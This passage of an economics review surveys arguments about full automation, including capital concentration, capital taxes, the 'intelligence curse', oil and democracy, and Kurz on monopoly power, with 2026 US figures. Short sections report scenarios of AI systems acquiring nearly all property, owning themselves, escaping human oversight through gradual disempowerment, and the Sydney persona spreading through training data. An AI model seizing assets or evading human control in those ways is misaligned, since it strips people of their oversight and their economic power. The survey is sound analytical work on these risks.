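Trammell and Patel think that if everyone then saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. They expect it to keep rising because people's saving rates and returns differ.

Small differences in saving can grow into large differences in wealth. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. If one family reinvests four-fifths of the income and the other reinvests half, their fortunes grow by 8% and 5% a year. After a century, the first family is about 17 times as rich as the second. Today, its extra saving would help to limit the gap by pushing down returns and raising other people's wages, but this would not happen under full automation.

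Rich people can also earn higher returns, because good advice and access to the best investments have fixed costs that a large fortune covers easily. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Private companies could widen this gap, because small investors mostly can't buy into them. Trammell and Patel calculate that private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. One likely reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and that the company would rather keep secret.

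This trend isn't certain to continue. Trammell and Patel's example of an investment closed to ordinary savers was Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which has since become part of his rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX shares began trading publicly in June 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy them, but the listing also made Musk the world's first trillionaire, because he had owned so much of the company while it was private and growing. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might make it easier to value private companies and pool small savings, but they doubt that the poor will ever earn higher returns than the rich.

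New entrepreneurs currently limit the power of old fortunes, since founders and early employees keep part of what a successful company earns. If AI systems founded companies instead, the owners of those systems would keep all of the earnings.

### Poor countries and heirs

The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Their many workers lack equipment and know-how, so imported machines and methods can make them much more productive, as in Bangladesh's garment factories. If machines no longer need workers, an investor has no special reason to build in a country with a lot of cheap labour. Trammell and Patel think that, to a first approximation, each country's relative income would then be fixed by how much capital it started with.

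Some poor countries could still earn money from natural resources, as the Gulf states do when American firms build data centres there. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Young people would be in a similar position to poor countries. Most now start with little and save out of their wages. Without valuable work, their wealth would depend on how much their parents passed on to them. A family that spent its fortune would have almost no way to rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending too fast. They also expect charitable foundations to own a growing share of the world's wealth. In the very long run, the richest would be those who started rich, saved nearly everything, and took enough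 risk to grow their wealth quickly without going bankrupt.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude, like Piketty, that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop wealth from concentrating. They think this tax would in some ways be easier to justify than today's taxes. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, which would be unnecessary if robots did the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

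The tax would have a serious drawback, because taxing capital discourages saving, and growth in a fully automated economy depends on how much people save. After the economist Tom Holden made a similar point, Trammell and Patel added that the government could tax consumption at a flat rate and pay everyone an equal share of the revenue. This wouldn't discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent the money. But it would leave the capital, and any power that comes with it, with the same few people.

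Trammell and Patel also consider several smaller measures. Taxing large inheritances might discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive, since around half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to spend. Taxes on natural resources slow growth very little, but can't raise more than the 5% or so of income that those resources earn. Governments could make it easier for small investors to pool their money, push companies to list their shares, or require rich people to spend a minimum amount each year.

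The hardest problem with taxing capital is that it can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. She would need most of a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country if capital earned 5% a year, but less than a year if it earned 100%. Robot factories could also be built almost anywhere, because they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

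Large countries can currently pressure tax havens because havens have small economies. In 2010, for example, the United States made Switzerland give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks. But under full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

California already offers a small example of the problem. Campaigners there gathered enough signatures in 2026 to put a one-time tax on billionaires to a vote. The rate would be 5%, according to The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*. The Spokesman-Review reported that at least 12 billionaires had left the state by June, while 23 people had become Californian billionaires by moving in or getting richer. These counts don't show whether such taxes drive capital away, because a few very rich people can take a lot of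 money with them.

### Who would really pay

Albrecht argues that workers would bear much of a capital tax even if every country imposed it, because people can avoid the tax by not saving. Suppose savers insist on 3% a year after tax. If the government takes half of their return, capital must earn 6% before tax for them to save. Firms won't pay that much until capital becomes scarcer. With fewer machines, each worker produces less and earns less.

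One can follow this through in the earlier example with s = 2, where machines lose 10% of their value each year:

| | No tax | 50% tax on net capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Units of capital | 27.6 | 9 |
| Wages | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0.27 |
| Owners' income after depreciation and tax | 0.83 | 0.27 |

Even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up with 1.39, about 13% less than without the tax. This supports Albrecht's warning, but the owners lose two-thirds of their income, so the gap between owners and workers shrinks greatly. Both sides can be right about the tax, because Albrecht is mainly concerned with how much workers have, and Trammell and Patel are concerned with how much more the owners have.

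The result depends on savers refusing to accept a return below 3%. In the short run they have little choice but to accept less, because the machines are already built. The very rich may also keep saving at lower returns, because they have more than they could spend or want the influence that wealth brings. The more they do so, the more of the tax they bear themselves.

Albrecht's objection matters most in the decades before full automation. Once wages are a negligible part of income, a capital tax can hardly reduce them, although it still slows growth. A government that expects full automation could therefore prepare a capital tax but hold off on a high rate while most people still live on wages. If it waits, however, owners of capital may gain enough political influence to block the tax, a possibility that Kurz examines.

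### Whether ownership would last

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks they leave the least plausible premises unstated. People would have to remain the main owners of capital and stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Courts and governments would also have to respect private property indefinitely, even when one person owned a galaxy.

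The best investor in such a world would be an AI system. If AI systems could own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with nearly all of it. If they couldn't, he thinks the legal system would work poorly, since AI systems would be doing most of the buying and selling. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligent AI to waving a handwritten ownership claim at the sea.

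History gives these doubts some support. The East India Company had its own army but eventually lost its territories to the Crown. Property rights depend on someone to enforce them, and whoever enforces them can change them. This counts against Trammell and Patel's forecast, but also against Mowshowitz's pessimism, because a government strong enough to take a trillionaire's fortune could also share it out. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters stay in control. If they don't, he thinks the outcome depends on whoever has taken over, and that studying how wealth is distributed among people misses the bigger problem.

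Trammell and Patel discuss whether democracy could survive once production no longer needed workers. They suggest that people might keep a say because they could still do a lot of damage, for example with engineered viruses. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. He added that a government facing this threat would have a strong reason to keep its population small and closely controlled.

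Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter much in itself. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. In an economy that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. This is a fair answer to people who worry about poverty, provided somebody with power chooses to collect the tax. Mowshowitz agrees that people with no capital and no valuable work would live on charity.

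### The labour share and household wealth in 2026

Official US figures have moved in the direction Trammell and Patel expect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labour's share of output in businesses outside farming at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. On a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of domestic income in the same quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times as *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

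Wealth has also become more concentrated. The top 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth and the bottom half held 2.3%, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

| US measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits, share of domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | About 58% (1970) |
| Domestic corporate profits before tax, share of domestic income | 13.2% (third quarter of 2026) | 9% (average in the year before the pandemic) |
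| Top 1%'s share of household wealth | 32.5% (reported November 2026) | 22.8% (September 1989) |

The 1989 wealth figure comes from Duren, in *As the 1 percent get richer*. All of these numbers are estimates. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share for the second quarter at 52.8%, then revised its data going back to 2021. The later figure of 53.0% is still the record low in the revised series, so labour's share didn't rise between the two announcements. The wealth figures combine quarterly national accounts with a household survey done only every three years, according to FRED's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

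Labour's share began falling in the 1970s, long before modern AI. The Hindustan Times article lists several causes, including cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Labour's share would fall if machines could replace workers more easily, but it would also fall if monopoly profits rose, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. American businesses also still need workers. They used 0.2% more hours of work in the third quarter than a year earlier, while real hourly pay rose by 1.0% and output per hour by 2.1%. So workers are gaining, but more slowly than the economy as a whole, as in the right-hand column of the first table.

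The recent rise in the top 1%'s share of wealth comes mainly from share prices. The economist Moritz Kuhn told The Straits Times that inequality has become a race between the housing market and the stock market, which fits Trammell and Patel's point about who owns houses and who owns shares. CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* attributes much of 2025's stock market gain to investment in AI. Piketty described fortunes that compound slowly, but so far this rise depends on share prices that reflect what investors expect AI to earn, and a crash could reverse it within months.

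Piketty himself told Stateline, in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review, that there is "nothing natural" about the recent concentration and that "it's all due to policies." His data put the top 1%'s share at nearly half just before the Great Depression, after which it fell for decades. If machines become true substitutes for labour, though, accumulation would no longer push returns down and wages up, so policy would have to work against it rather than with its help.

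Comparisons between industries would be a better early test than the national totals. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that advanced economies with more capital per worker have tended to have smaller capital shares, as one would expect if capital and labour are complements. If machines are becoming easy to substitute for workers, that pattern should reverse, probably first in the industries that use the most AI. Another sign would be a steady fall in the human work needed to reproduce machines. Trammell discusses the problem of measuring this in an interview with Forethought. One could count the hours of human labour behind each new data centre or robot, including suppliers' hours, and see whether they are heading towards zero.

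## Drago and Laine: when governments and firms no longer need workers

Trammell and Patel mainly consider who would own the wealth if machines did all the work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine consider how governments and companies would then treat everybody else. They think governments and companies invest in people largely because people's work makes them money, and would have less reason to do so if AI could do the work instead. The title refers to the resource curse, the claim that states funded by oil or minerals tend to neglect and repress their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

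### Emptying the company from the bottom

Drago and Laine start with a large office-based company that has many junior employees and few senior ones. Every year it hires graduates, gives them the simplest work and trains some of them to replace people higher up. Then an AI system becomes available that does a junior employee's job faster and better for $10,000 a year. Most firms would hire fewer new juniors rather than dismiss all their current ones at once, because the system would still make mistakes and mass layoffs look bad.

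As AI improved, hiring would shrink at the next level up too. A recession or a bad quarter might then lead a firm to dismiss its remaining juniors. Eventually AI would do the middle managers' work, leaving only the top executives, and the boards of a few firms might replace even them. Drago and Laine call this process "pyramid replacement". A company that kept its staff could lose customers to cheaper rivals. They admit that the last stage is speculative, and that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow the process.

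The recent fall in entry-level hiring in some occupations exposed to AI fits the first stage, but the later stages don't follow automatically. A firm that stops training juniors is betting that AI will be able to do its senior employees' jobs by the time they leave. If AI can't, experienced workers will become scarce and their bargaining power will rise.

### Money and talent

Drago and Laine also expect capital to become more important and talent less so. Talent is hard to buy today because brilliant people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about pay. But anyone who could afford the computing power could run many copies of a brilliant AI researcher and choose what they worked on. Like Trammell and Patel, Drago and Laine think AI could replace company founders too.

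This would remove one of the main ways people without money become powerful. Drago and Laine imagine a future in which someone is powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. They expect politics to change less, because most voters will probably want human politicians.

They also doubt that governments would share the wealth. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. But a government doesn't have to make people equal to keep them out of poverty. Sweden, for example, has a generous welfare state and a very unequal distribution of wealth.

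### The return on educating a child

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations care about people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. As an invented example of the financial motive, suppose educating a child costs a government 100,000 and raises the child's lifetime wages by 500,000. With a 30% tax, the government gets back 150,000. If automation cuts the wage gain to 200,000, it gets back only 60,000, less than it spent.

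| Invented example | Before automation | After automation | After automation, with cheaper schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of schooling | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Added lifetime wages | 500,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Added tax at 30% | 150,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Government's gain or loss | +50,000 | −40,000 | +10,000 |

The last column shows that AI could also preserve the incentive by making education cheaper. But if schooling no longer raised wages at all, even a very cheap school would lose money. Drago and Laine use similar reasoning to answer people who say that parents will always want human teachers. They reply that parents may well want them, but somebody still has to pay for the school.

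The example leaves out votes. Governments spend large sums on pensions and health care for retired people, partly because retired people vote, even though most of them will never repay the money in taxes. Full automation could make a country much richer, so its voters could demand good schools and afford them. Losing the financial motive would therefore matter much less in a working democracy than in a dictatorship.

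Altruism matters too, but it is less dependable. In 2021 the US government increased its payments to families with children, and child poverty fell sharply. Congress let the increase expire, and child poverty rose again the next year. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that great wealth would make generosity easier to afford but warns against relying on this, because neither greed nor rivalry between countries has a natural limit.

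### The threat of revolt

People without a vote can still rebel, and Acemoglu and Robinson, who proposed the narrow corridor, think this explains much of how democracy came about. In their account, an elite facing a possible revolution can use force, promise to share its wealth, or give people the vote. The elite could break a promise once the threat had passed, so giving people the vote is more convincing because it gives them power over later decisions.

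Another invented example shows how AI could change the elite's choice. Suppose the elite would lose 100 in a successful revolution, which has a 40% chance of happening, so its expected loss is 40. If it would lose 25 under democracy and 50 through repression, democracy is its best option. If surveillance and armed drones reduce the loss from repression to 10, dictatorship becomes the better option. Repression would hurt the elite more today partly because soldiers may refuse to shoot.

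Workers can also pressure a government by striking. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. Both became democracies after about two generations. But China has educated hundreds of millions of workers without becoming a democracy.

Fear of revolt can lead a dictator to spend more on his people's welfare. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchs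 to build welfare states. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion when he took power in 1970.

Drago and Laine don't think this would protect people from a dictator with advanced AI. The ruler could withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed. Surveillance could also expose plots early, and drones could defeat an uprising.

Drago and Laine find a precedent in research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was so scarce that small elites in chariots could dominate the battlefield, whereas iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, so power spread more widely. AI resembles both metals, since anyone can download a good model but few organisations own a large data centre. As with the stirrup, though, weapons alone don't determine a society's politics. The Assyrian kings, for example, ruled as despots even though they had large armies with iron weapons.

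### Disempowerment that nobody intends

Drago and Laine mostly describe people at the top responding to bad incentives. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published three months earlier, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people at the top could also lose control, without anyone planning it.

Drago and Laine use coffee to explain how the economy serves people today. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it to earn money, and most customers can pay for it because they have earned money too. If wages disappeared, ordinary people would have much less influence on what the economy produced. In "relative disempowerment", people might live comfortably on investments or benefits while a growing share of the economy served AI systems. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

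One objection is that as long as people own the AI systems, somebody's wishes still guide the economy, so power would be concentrated rather than lost by everyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force owners to hand more and more decisions to AI, which would make them too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to check. An owner might then be very rich but have little idea what the company was doing. How far this goes depends on how fierce the competition is and how well people can control AI.

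Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also write, recommend and pass on ideas, harmful ideas could survive without human followers. An early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and people later found it easy to make unrelated models behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm and companies learned to suppress it, which suggests people can still correct such patterns when they notice them.

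Changes in one area could make changes in another harder to reverse. As in Acemoglu and Johnson's account, companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of the money to gain political influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could lead voters to demand restrictions on AI long before they lost the power to impose them.

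### Oil and dictatorship

Researchers have tested the claim about oil far more thoroughly than the claims about AI. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and the level of democracy five years earlier. When fuel exports' share of the economy rose by one standard deviation, a country's democracy score was 0.49 points lower five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. Minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the argument about labour, because farming needs many more workers for the same value of exports.

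Ross suggested several explanations. Oil lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more police and soldiers, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Critics of the tax explanation include the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes. Waterbury found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

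Oil states may also differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing each country with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used this method.

Haber and Menaldo's challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) centers on this problem. They used data going back to 1800 to examine 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Greater resource wealth was associated with less democracy in only 8 of them and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 had no clear pattern.

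Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found a curse that began around 1980. Before the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. One study they cite estimates that the governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

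| Period | Yearly chance of a transition to democracy, without oil | Yearly chance, with oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

The table also shows a weakness in Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country results. Much of the world became more democratic after the 1970s, so an oil state could become slightly more democratic and still fall far behind other countries. The result holds with fixed effects, but oil is only one influence among many, and it explained about 3% of the variation in oil producers' democracy scores over time after 1984. Andersen and Ross also acknowledge they can't prove that governments' new oil income caused the change.

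Other studies have reached different conclusions. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and freedom. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Dunning argues that this is because oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear democracy.

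In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That seems to be the best-supported version of the claim, at least for the period since 1980 and outside Latin America.

### Countries that were democracies first

For people in today's democracies, whether oil has destroyed democracies matters more than whether it has preserved dictatorships, and on average it doesn't seem to have destroyed them. Andersen and Ross cite other studies finding that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no average effect on existing democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites similar results from Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

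Norway is the best-known example. When it discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and the country has saved more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Venezuela was also a democracy when it nationalised its oil industry in 1976, and it remained one for more than 20 years, but Hugo Chávez and his successor then used oil money to help dismantle its democracy.

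Norway's wealth may have protected it as much as its democracy did. Ross estimated that a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year from a country of 20 million people would lower the country's democracy score by 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. Countries that were democratic before they found oil also tended to be richer, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or democracy protected them. Most advanced democracies today have both advantages.

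If AI affects politics as oil does, rich democracies will probably survive it, and the greater danger is that dictatorships will become even harder to remove. But AI could reduce the need for workers much further than oil does. Norway, an oil-rich democracy, still needs its people to work, and most of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. No democracy has ever managed without its citizens' labour, so Norway's success is only weak evidence about what would happen under full automation.

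### Who would collect the profits

In most oil states the government owns the oil, but private companies own most advanced AI, so a government can get a share of AI profits only by taxing these companies or owning part of them. *The Intelligence Curse* therefore suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Rich countries still get most of their revenue from people's wages and spending, so by this measure the curse is a long way off.

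The history of oil suggests a trade-off in taxing AI companies. Oil became a problem for democracy when governments, instead of foreign companies, started collecting most of the profits. Heavy taxes on AI companies might similarly free a government from depending on its people, but light taxes would leave the money with a few owners. Heavy taxes are probably the smaller risk in a secure democracy, where voters would have some control over how the government spent the money, but a dictator could spend it on repression.

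AI may also be less profitable than oil, because rivals can often match an AI model within months, while nobody can copy an oilfield. If rivals keep catching up this quickly, much of the gain could go to customers through lower prices, or to the owners of scarce chips, land and energy. Workers still wouldn't regain their bargaining power, because employers could replace them with AI just as easily.

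### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible and to strengthen democracy in the meantime. They also want better protection against disasters, because they expect governments to respond to an AI catastrophe by concentrating power. They want governments to fund defences such as disease monitoring and more secure software, on the model of the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. But such defences can take years to build, while a dangerous open-weight model could spread within days.

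To keep people useful, Drago and Laine favour AI tools that help people do their work, rather than agents that replace them, and cheap models that small firms can adapt using their own knowledge. Later, people would have AI agents that knew their judgement and tastes in detail and earned them an income. Drago and Laine also want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. The ban would address Kulveit and colleagues' fear that AI systems could end up owning themselves, but it wouldn't stop a human board from approving whatever its AI recommended.

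It is hard to see why personal agents would keep earning money for their users. Once an agent has learned its user's judgement, customers may no longer need the user, and a company with more computing power could run a better agent. Drago and Laine concede that helping people work isn't a permanent solution and may make incomes more unequal. They think whether cheap agents can compete depends on how much advantage extra intelligence brings, and they know of no general answer. They make a stronger case for delaying automation, since voters will have little chance to respond if a society automates most of its work within one election cycle.

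Drago and Laine's political proposals include campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that track lobbying. They also suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays part of the proceeds to citizens. Only a government that already answers to its voters is likely to adopt these measures, so it would be best to start while people still have leverage.

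Politicians can also cut payments from a public fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half because the state was short of money. A constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs, which Drago and Laine also propose, would be harder to undo.

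## Kurz: monopoly profits and political influence

Drago and Laine look ahead to governments and firms that no longer need workers. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz thinks concentrated wealth has been damaging American democracy since the 1980s. In *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (May 2026), he argues that innovation gives a few companies monopoly profits that competition doesn't remove. The companies' owners use some of this money to gain political power, while workers who lose their livelihoods turn against democracy. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Private Power and the Decline Of Democracy*, Kurz concludes that only regulated capitalism can support democracy.

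### Why monopolies last

Kurz (2024) argues in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* that competition over technology works differently from competition over price. Ten bakeries that compete on price may all survive with lower profits, but a race to build the best search engine leaves one or two winners. Kurz is replying to the many economists who expect a monopoly based on an invention to be temporary because a rival will eventually come up with something better.

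The winner can then protect its lead by updating its product, buying rivals and taking out more patents. In Project Syndicate's *Mordecai Kurz Says More*, Kurz describes how General Electric built a "patent pyramid" around the light bulb. The company patented every component, including the glass and the casing, and almost all the equipment for making bulbs. This kept competitors out long after the main patent on Thomas Edison's carbon filament expired in 1897. In 1909 General Electric introduced the tungsten filament, which gave it a new lead.

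A company can have this kind of power without selling most of the world's phones. In 2021, iPhones made up only 22% of smartphones sold but about 44% of smartphone revenue.

Kurz says a monopoly might produce as little as half of what competing firms would. Suppose each unit costs $20 to make, and customers would take 100 units if they were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Competing firms would sell 80 units at $20. A monopolist earns most by selling 40 at $60, for a profit of $1,600. The monopolist also needs about half as many workers and machines, so in Kurz's view monopolies hurt ordinary savers as well as workers.

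Small companies are often reluctant to fight a dominant firm, and Kurz thinks this makes it easy for the dominant firm to buy them. Founders therefore have a reason to build something a large company will want to buy rather than something that could replace that company. An OECD study, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), found that large incumbents frequently acquire AI start-ups. For example, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open-weight models, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026). Nvidia says the purchase will make AI more open and accessible.

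Ties to a large company can also help a start-up compete. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* argues that minority investments and cloud-computing agreements give young AI firms resources they would otherwise lack. OpenAI took billions of dollars from Microsoft, Anthropic took billions from Amazon and Google, and both now compete with their investors. But they can compete only because nobody bought them outright, so their success is compatible with Kurz's proposal to strictly limit acquisitions.

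### How Kurz measures monopoly wealth

Kurz set out his method in an earlier book, *The Market Power of Technology* (2023). Economists usually divide a company's income between labour and capital, but Kurz divides it three ways. Workers receive wages, and the people who financed the company's equipment, buildings and inventories receive the market rate of interest. He counts the rest as monopoly profit. "Monopoly wealth" is what investors will pay today for the monopoly profits they expect in future.

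Here is an invented company:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Yearly income, after depreciation | 20 |
| Wages | 12 |
| Interest on capital (5% of 40) | 2 |
| Monopoly profit | 6 |
| Market value of all shares and bonds | 120 |
| Capital | 40 |
| Monopoly wealth | 80 |

Monopoly profit is 30% of this company's income. For the US corporate sector, Kurz estimates that the figure reached 31% in the first Gilded Age, the decades before the First World War, and has reached about 25% since 1981. He also estimates that monopoly wealth made up 75% of the value of American shares in 2019. That percentage is so high partly because companies had financed most of their capital with bonds. If the invented company had financed all of its capital with bonds, its shares would be worth $80 billion, all of it monopoly wealth.

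Kurz explains large fortunes differently from Trammell and Patel, who describe rich families saving and reinvesting for generations. In his account, a founder can become a billionaire as soon as investors expect the company to earn monopoly profits.

In a review that DT Next ran as *Is techno-monopoly inevitable?*, the economist and venture capitalist William Janeway objects that Kurz treats everything produced by research and development as market power. Software and designs cost money to produce, and investors would expect a return on that money even in a competitive market. If the invented company had spent $30 billion on software, a 5% return would be $1.5 billion. The company's monopoly profit would then fall to $4.5 billion, or 22.5% of income, and its monopoly wealth to $50 billion.

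Janeway also points out that Kurz's measure rose throughout the Great Depression, even though reported corporate profits turned negative. The estimates are therefore fairly good evidence that company values depend less on machines and buildings than they used to, but they probably overstate how much of the difference comes from monopoly.

### Two Gilded Ages

Kurz thinks the United States has been through this before:

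| Period | Business | Government |
|---|---|---|
| First Gilded Age, about 1870 to 1914 | More than 2,000 firms merged into 157 between 1895 and 1904 | Did little to restrain monopolies until Theodore Roosevelt began enforcing antitrust law after 1901 |
| New Deal decades, 1930s to about 1980 | Long growth, with widely shared gains | Franklin Roosevelt and his successors restrained business power |
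| Second Gilded Age, since 1981 | One or a few firms dominate each industry | Returned to free-market policies; courts tolerated monopolies that didn't raise current prices |

Kurz sees the same attitudes in both Gilded Ages. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller thought monopoly was "the law of God". In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that describes technologists as leading civilisation and lists social responsibility and risk management among the obstacles. Kurz considers both views anti-democratic.

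Kurz gives reformers much of the credit for the better decades in between, but the Depression and two world wars also destroyed fortunes. His own measure of market power was also rising in the 1930s, just as the New Deal began, which doesn't fit his account well. Comparing countries supports him better. In *Restoring lost livelihoods is essential for saving democracy*, an essay in IPS Journal, he says Scandinavia, Germany and Japan avoided such an unjust outcome by restoring what displaced workers had lost. These countries had access to much the same technology, so differences in policy probably mattered.

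### From wealth to political power

Wealthy people and companies can lobby officials, fund campaigns and own the platforms where people get their news. Kurz blames the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision for removing all restraints on the use of corporate wealth in elections. He slightly overstates the ruling's effect, since companies still can't donate directly to candidates for Congress. But they can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them.

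Monopoly profits, automation and foreign competition also harm democracy by leaving some people worse off. Kurz writes in IPS Journal that about two-thirds of displaced American factory workers ended up in low-paid, dead-end jobs and about a third left the labour force. He thinks these workers felt betrayed and that Donald Trump owes his electoral success to them.

Kurz goes further and says most participants in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, were formerly thriving workers who had been left behind. This is doubtful, because the political scientist Robert Pape found that about 40% of the first people arrested owned businesses or had white-collar jobs, and only 9% were unemployed. Economic decline may still have shaped the politics of the places they came from.

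The two effects can also work against each other. Angry voters may elect people whom wealthy donors oppose, as some did in 2026.

### Restoring livelihoods

Kurz wants to reduce market power directly. In Project Syndicate, he proposes higher standards for patents and a distinction between "primary" patents for novel inventions and "secondary" patents that build on them. Secondary patents would have shorter terms, which would make patent pyramids less useful.

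He would also tax the winners more. In 2024 he suggested a top income tax rate of nearly 50%. *The Trouble with Trillionaires*, Keen On's notes to an interview about the new book, instead gives a rate of 65% and a 45% corporate tax. Asked whether billionaires would leave, Kurz replied, "Others will come instead of them."

His most distinctive proposal is a legal duty to restore livelihoods that people lose because of public policy or private decisions that it supports. He asks readers to imagine that everyone in 1980 had known what free-market policies would do to workers without degrees. Those workers were a majority of voters, so they would have blocked the policies unless the winners had promised them a share. Nobody has such foresight, so he recommends insurance instead.

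The scheme in IPS Journal starts with advice on what a worker could learn to do. The government would then pay for retraining and support the family with living expenses, counselling, medical cover, childcare and, if necessary, the cost of moving. Afterwards, it would pay 20% of the worker's market wage for a year to encourage an employer to hire them. People too old to retrain would get a dignified retirement.

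The United States has tried a narrower version, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offers retraining to people who lost their jobs to imports. The economist Benjamin Hyman estimated its effect by using the fact that some applicants happened to get a more lenient official than others. Those who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

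AI creates two further problems for Kurz's plan. Retraining works only if there are jobs that AI won't soon replace too. Firms exposed to AI also seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff. Many of those affected therefore haven't lost a job that could be restored, and the plan would need to cover them too.

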